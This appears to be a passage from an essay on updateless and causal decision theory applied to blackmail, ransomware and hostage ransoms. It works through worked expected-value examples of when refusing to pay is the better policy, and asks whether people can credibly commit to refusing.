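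The low cost of an attack makes this worse. If an attack costs $5,000 and the ransom is $100,000, attacking is profitable as long as more than 5% of victims pay. Even a ban that covered nine-tenths of victims could leave attacks profitable, while every covered victim bore the full damage. The benefit of a ban depends on how many victims still pay, much as a responder who refuses an offer gains little if a second responder accepts.

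Companies can also make refusal cheaper without committing to anything, for example by keeping good backups. For the owner of the customer files, refusing was the better policy only against extorters who predicted her response correctly more than 95.2% of the time. If the threat had been to lock the files, and backups had cut her loss from $200,000 to $30,000, that threshold would have been 75%. Backups help even if nobody predicts her response, because they reduce the damage when she refuses and may spare her from considering payment, but they don't help against a threat to publish the files.

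### Can a person follow the policy?

Supporters of logical decision theories say that a person can simply see which policy is best and follow it, as the hitchhiker does when she pays the driver. People often do something similar when they keep an inconvenient promise to someone who couldn't enforce it.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni grants that such behaviour is useful but doubts that it has much to do with the new theories. Soares had argued that situations like Newcomb's problem are common in everyday life because people constantly leak information about how they will act. One of his examples is a job candidate who comes across as confident because she is going to be bold in the interview. DiGiovanni replies that her resolve *causes* her to seem confident, so CDT also recommends resolving to be bold. If she hasn't resolved to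 be bold and already looks shy, a sudden bold answer can't undo that impression.

DiGiovanni says the same about someone whose face shows that she is considering cheating. Others distrust her because she is seriously thinking about it. Given what she already knows about her own character and thoughts, she learns little more from her final choice about how she looked a moment earlier. A reader objected that managing one's expressions is never quite the same as being the kind of person who would act that way. DiGiovanni answered that being that kind of person seems to be a habit, which people build over time and which affects others in the ordinary way. The reader replied that trying to cultivate a habit still isn't the same as being that kind of person.

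If he is right, most people can get the benefits by forming good habits early, whatever they think about decision theory. The theories' recommendations differ only when a person never formed the habit, or when the habit can no longer affect anybody and keeping to it would leave the person much worse off. DiGiovanni also points out that deciding based on what one has just learned works well almost everywhere else, so an agent has to overcome a strong default to decide any other way. Other people know this and may not believe an agent who claims to have done so.

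Wavering can be worse than either policy. Suppose the owner of the customer files resolves never to pay, but would actually give in 40% of the time. An ex-employee who has bound himself to publish expects to gain

0.4 × $10,000 − 0.6 × $5,000 = $1,000

so he writes to her. She then expects to lose

0.4 × $10,000 + 0.6 × $200,000 = $124,000

She would have lost $10,000 if she had planned to pay from the start, and nothing if she had been reliably firm and he had known it. The advice to refuse is therefore good only for people who will follow it and whom others can recognise as firm. It most hurts people who overestimate their own firmness.

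She also can't easily show that she is refusing at random. She could instead build a record of refusals. A responder who refuses one in six offers of $4 would need about 17 such offers before the chance that she had accepted them all, and so looked like someone who never refuses, fell below 5%. The target in mechanical blackmail, who could safely pay 99.9% of the time, would need about 3,000 letters. Building a record works for a shop or an insurer, but not for someone who gets only one serious threat in her life.

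### Should she?

There is a good case for refusing when the stakes are small and the bargaining is repeated. A woman who turns down an insulting price loses little, and the people she deals with will learn from it. Her anger helps her somewhat to keep to her policy, and she can use updateless decision theory to correct it where it goes wrong. If she followed the theory, she would take the money in an impunity game, where refusing doesn't reduce the other player's share, and she would stop punishing a program that nobody will ever adjust. She would also accept slightly unfair offers most of the time, which angry people find hard.

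The case for refusing to pay is weak when the threat is rare, devastating and made by another human being. The blackmailer can seldom predict the victim's response well enough, and the victim can seldom make her resolve clear enough, for that resolve to deter the threat. She can protect herself better beforehand by keeping less material that could damage her, making backups, or making herself unable to pay. Once the threat has arrived, MacAskill and Schwarz's objection about the unlucky refuser applies fully. In most such cases UDT also recommends paying, because a policy of paying has higher expected utility.

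The decision also depends on harm to other people. If the ex-employee publishes the files, the owner's customers suffer too. Suppose there are 5,000 of them and each would lose $50. The damage from refusing is then $450,000 instead of $200,000, and the accuracy at which refusing becomes the better policy rises from 95.2% to 97.8%. An owner who counts only her own losses will refuse too readily. But paying also harms strangers, because it gives the ex-employee money and a reason to threaten another company. She can estimate the harm to her customers much better than the harm to strangers, so she will be tempted to ignore the latter.

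UDT appeals partly because the same person gains from deterrence and bears the loss when it fails. Her earlier self would have accepted the gamble, so she has some reason to stand by it. But a hostage whose family refuses to pay may never have accepted such a gamble, and he may die while future travellers get most of the benefit.

Before leaving home, a journalist or aid worker can tell her family and employer that she doesn't want them to pay a ransom. If they then refuse to pay, they are carrying out her policy instead of imposing their own. Citizens who vote for a ban on ransoms are in a similar position if none of them knows who will be kidnapped, though those who never travel are mostly risking other people's lives. A kidnapped child hasn't agreed to any such policy, and a parent who pays for her release is not making a mistake about decision theory.
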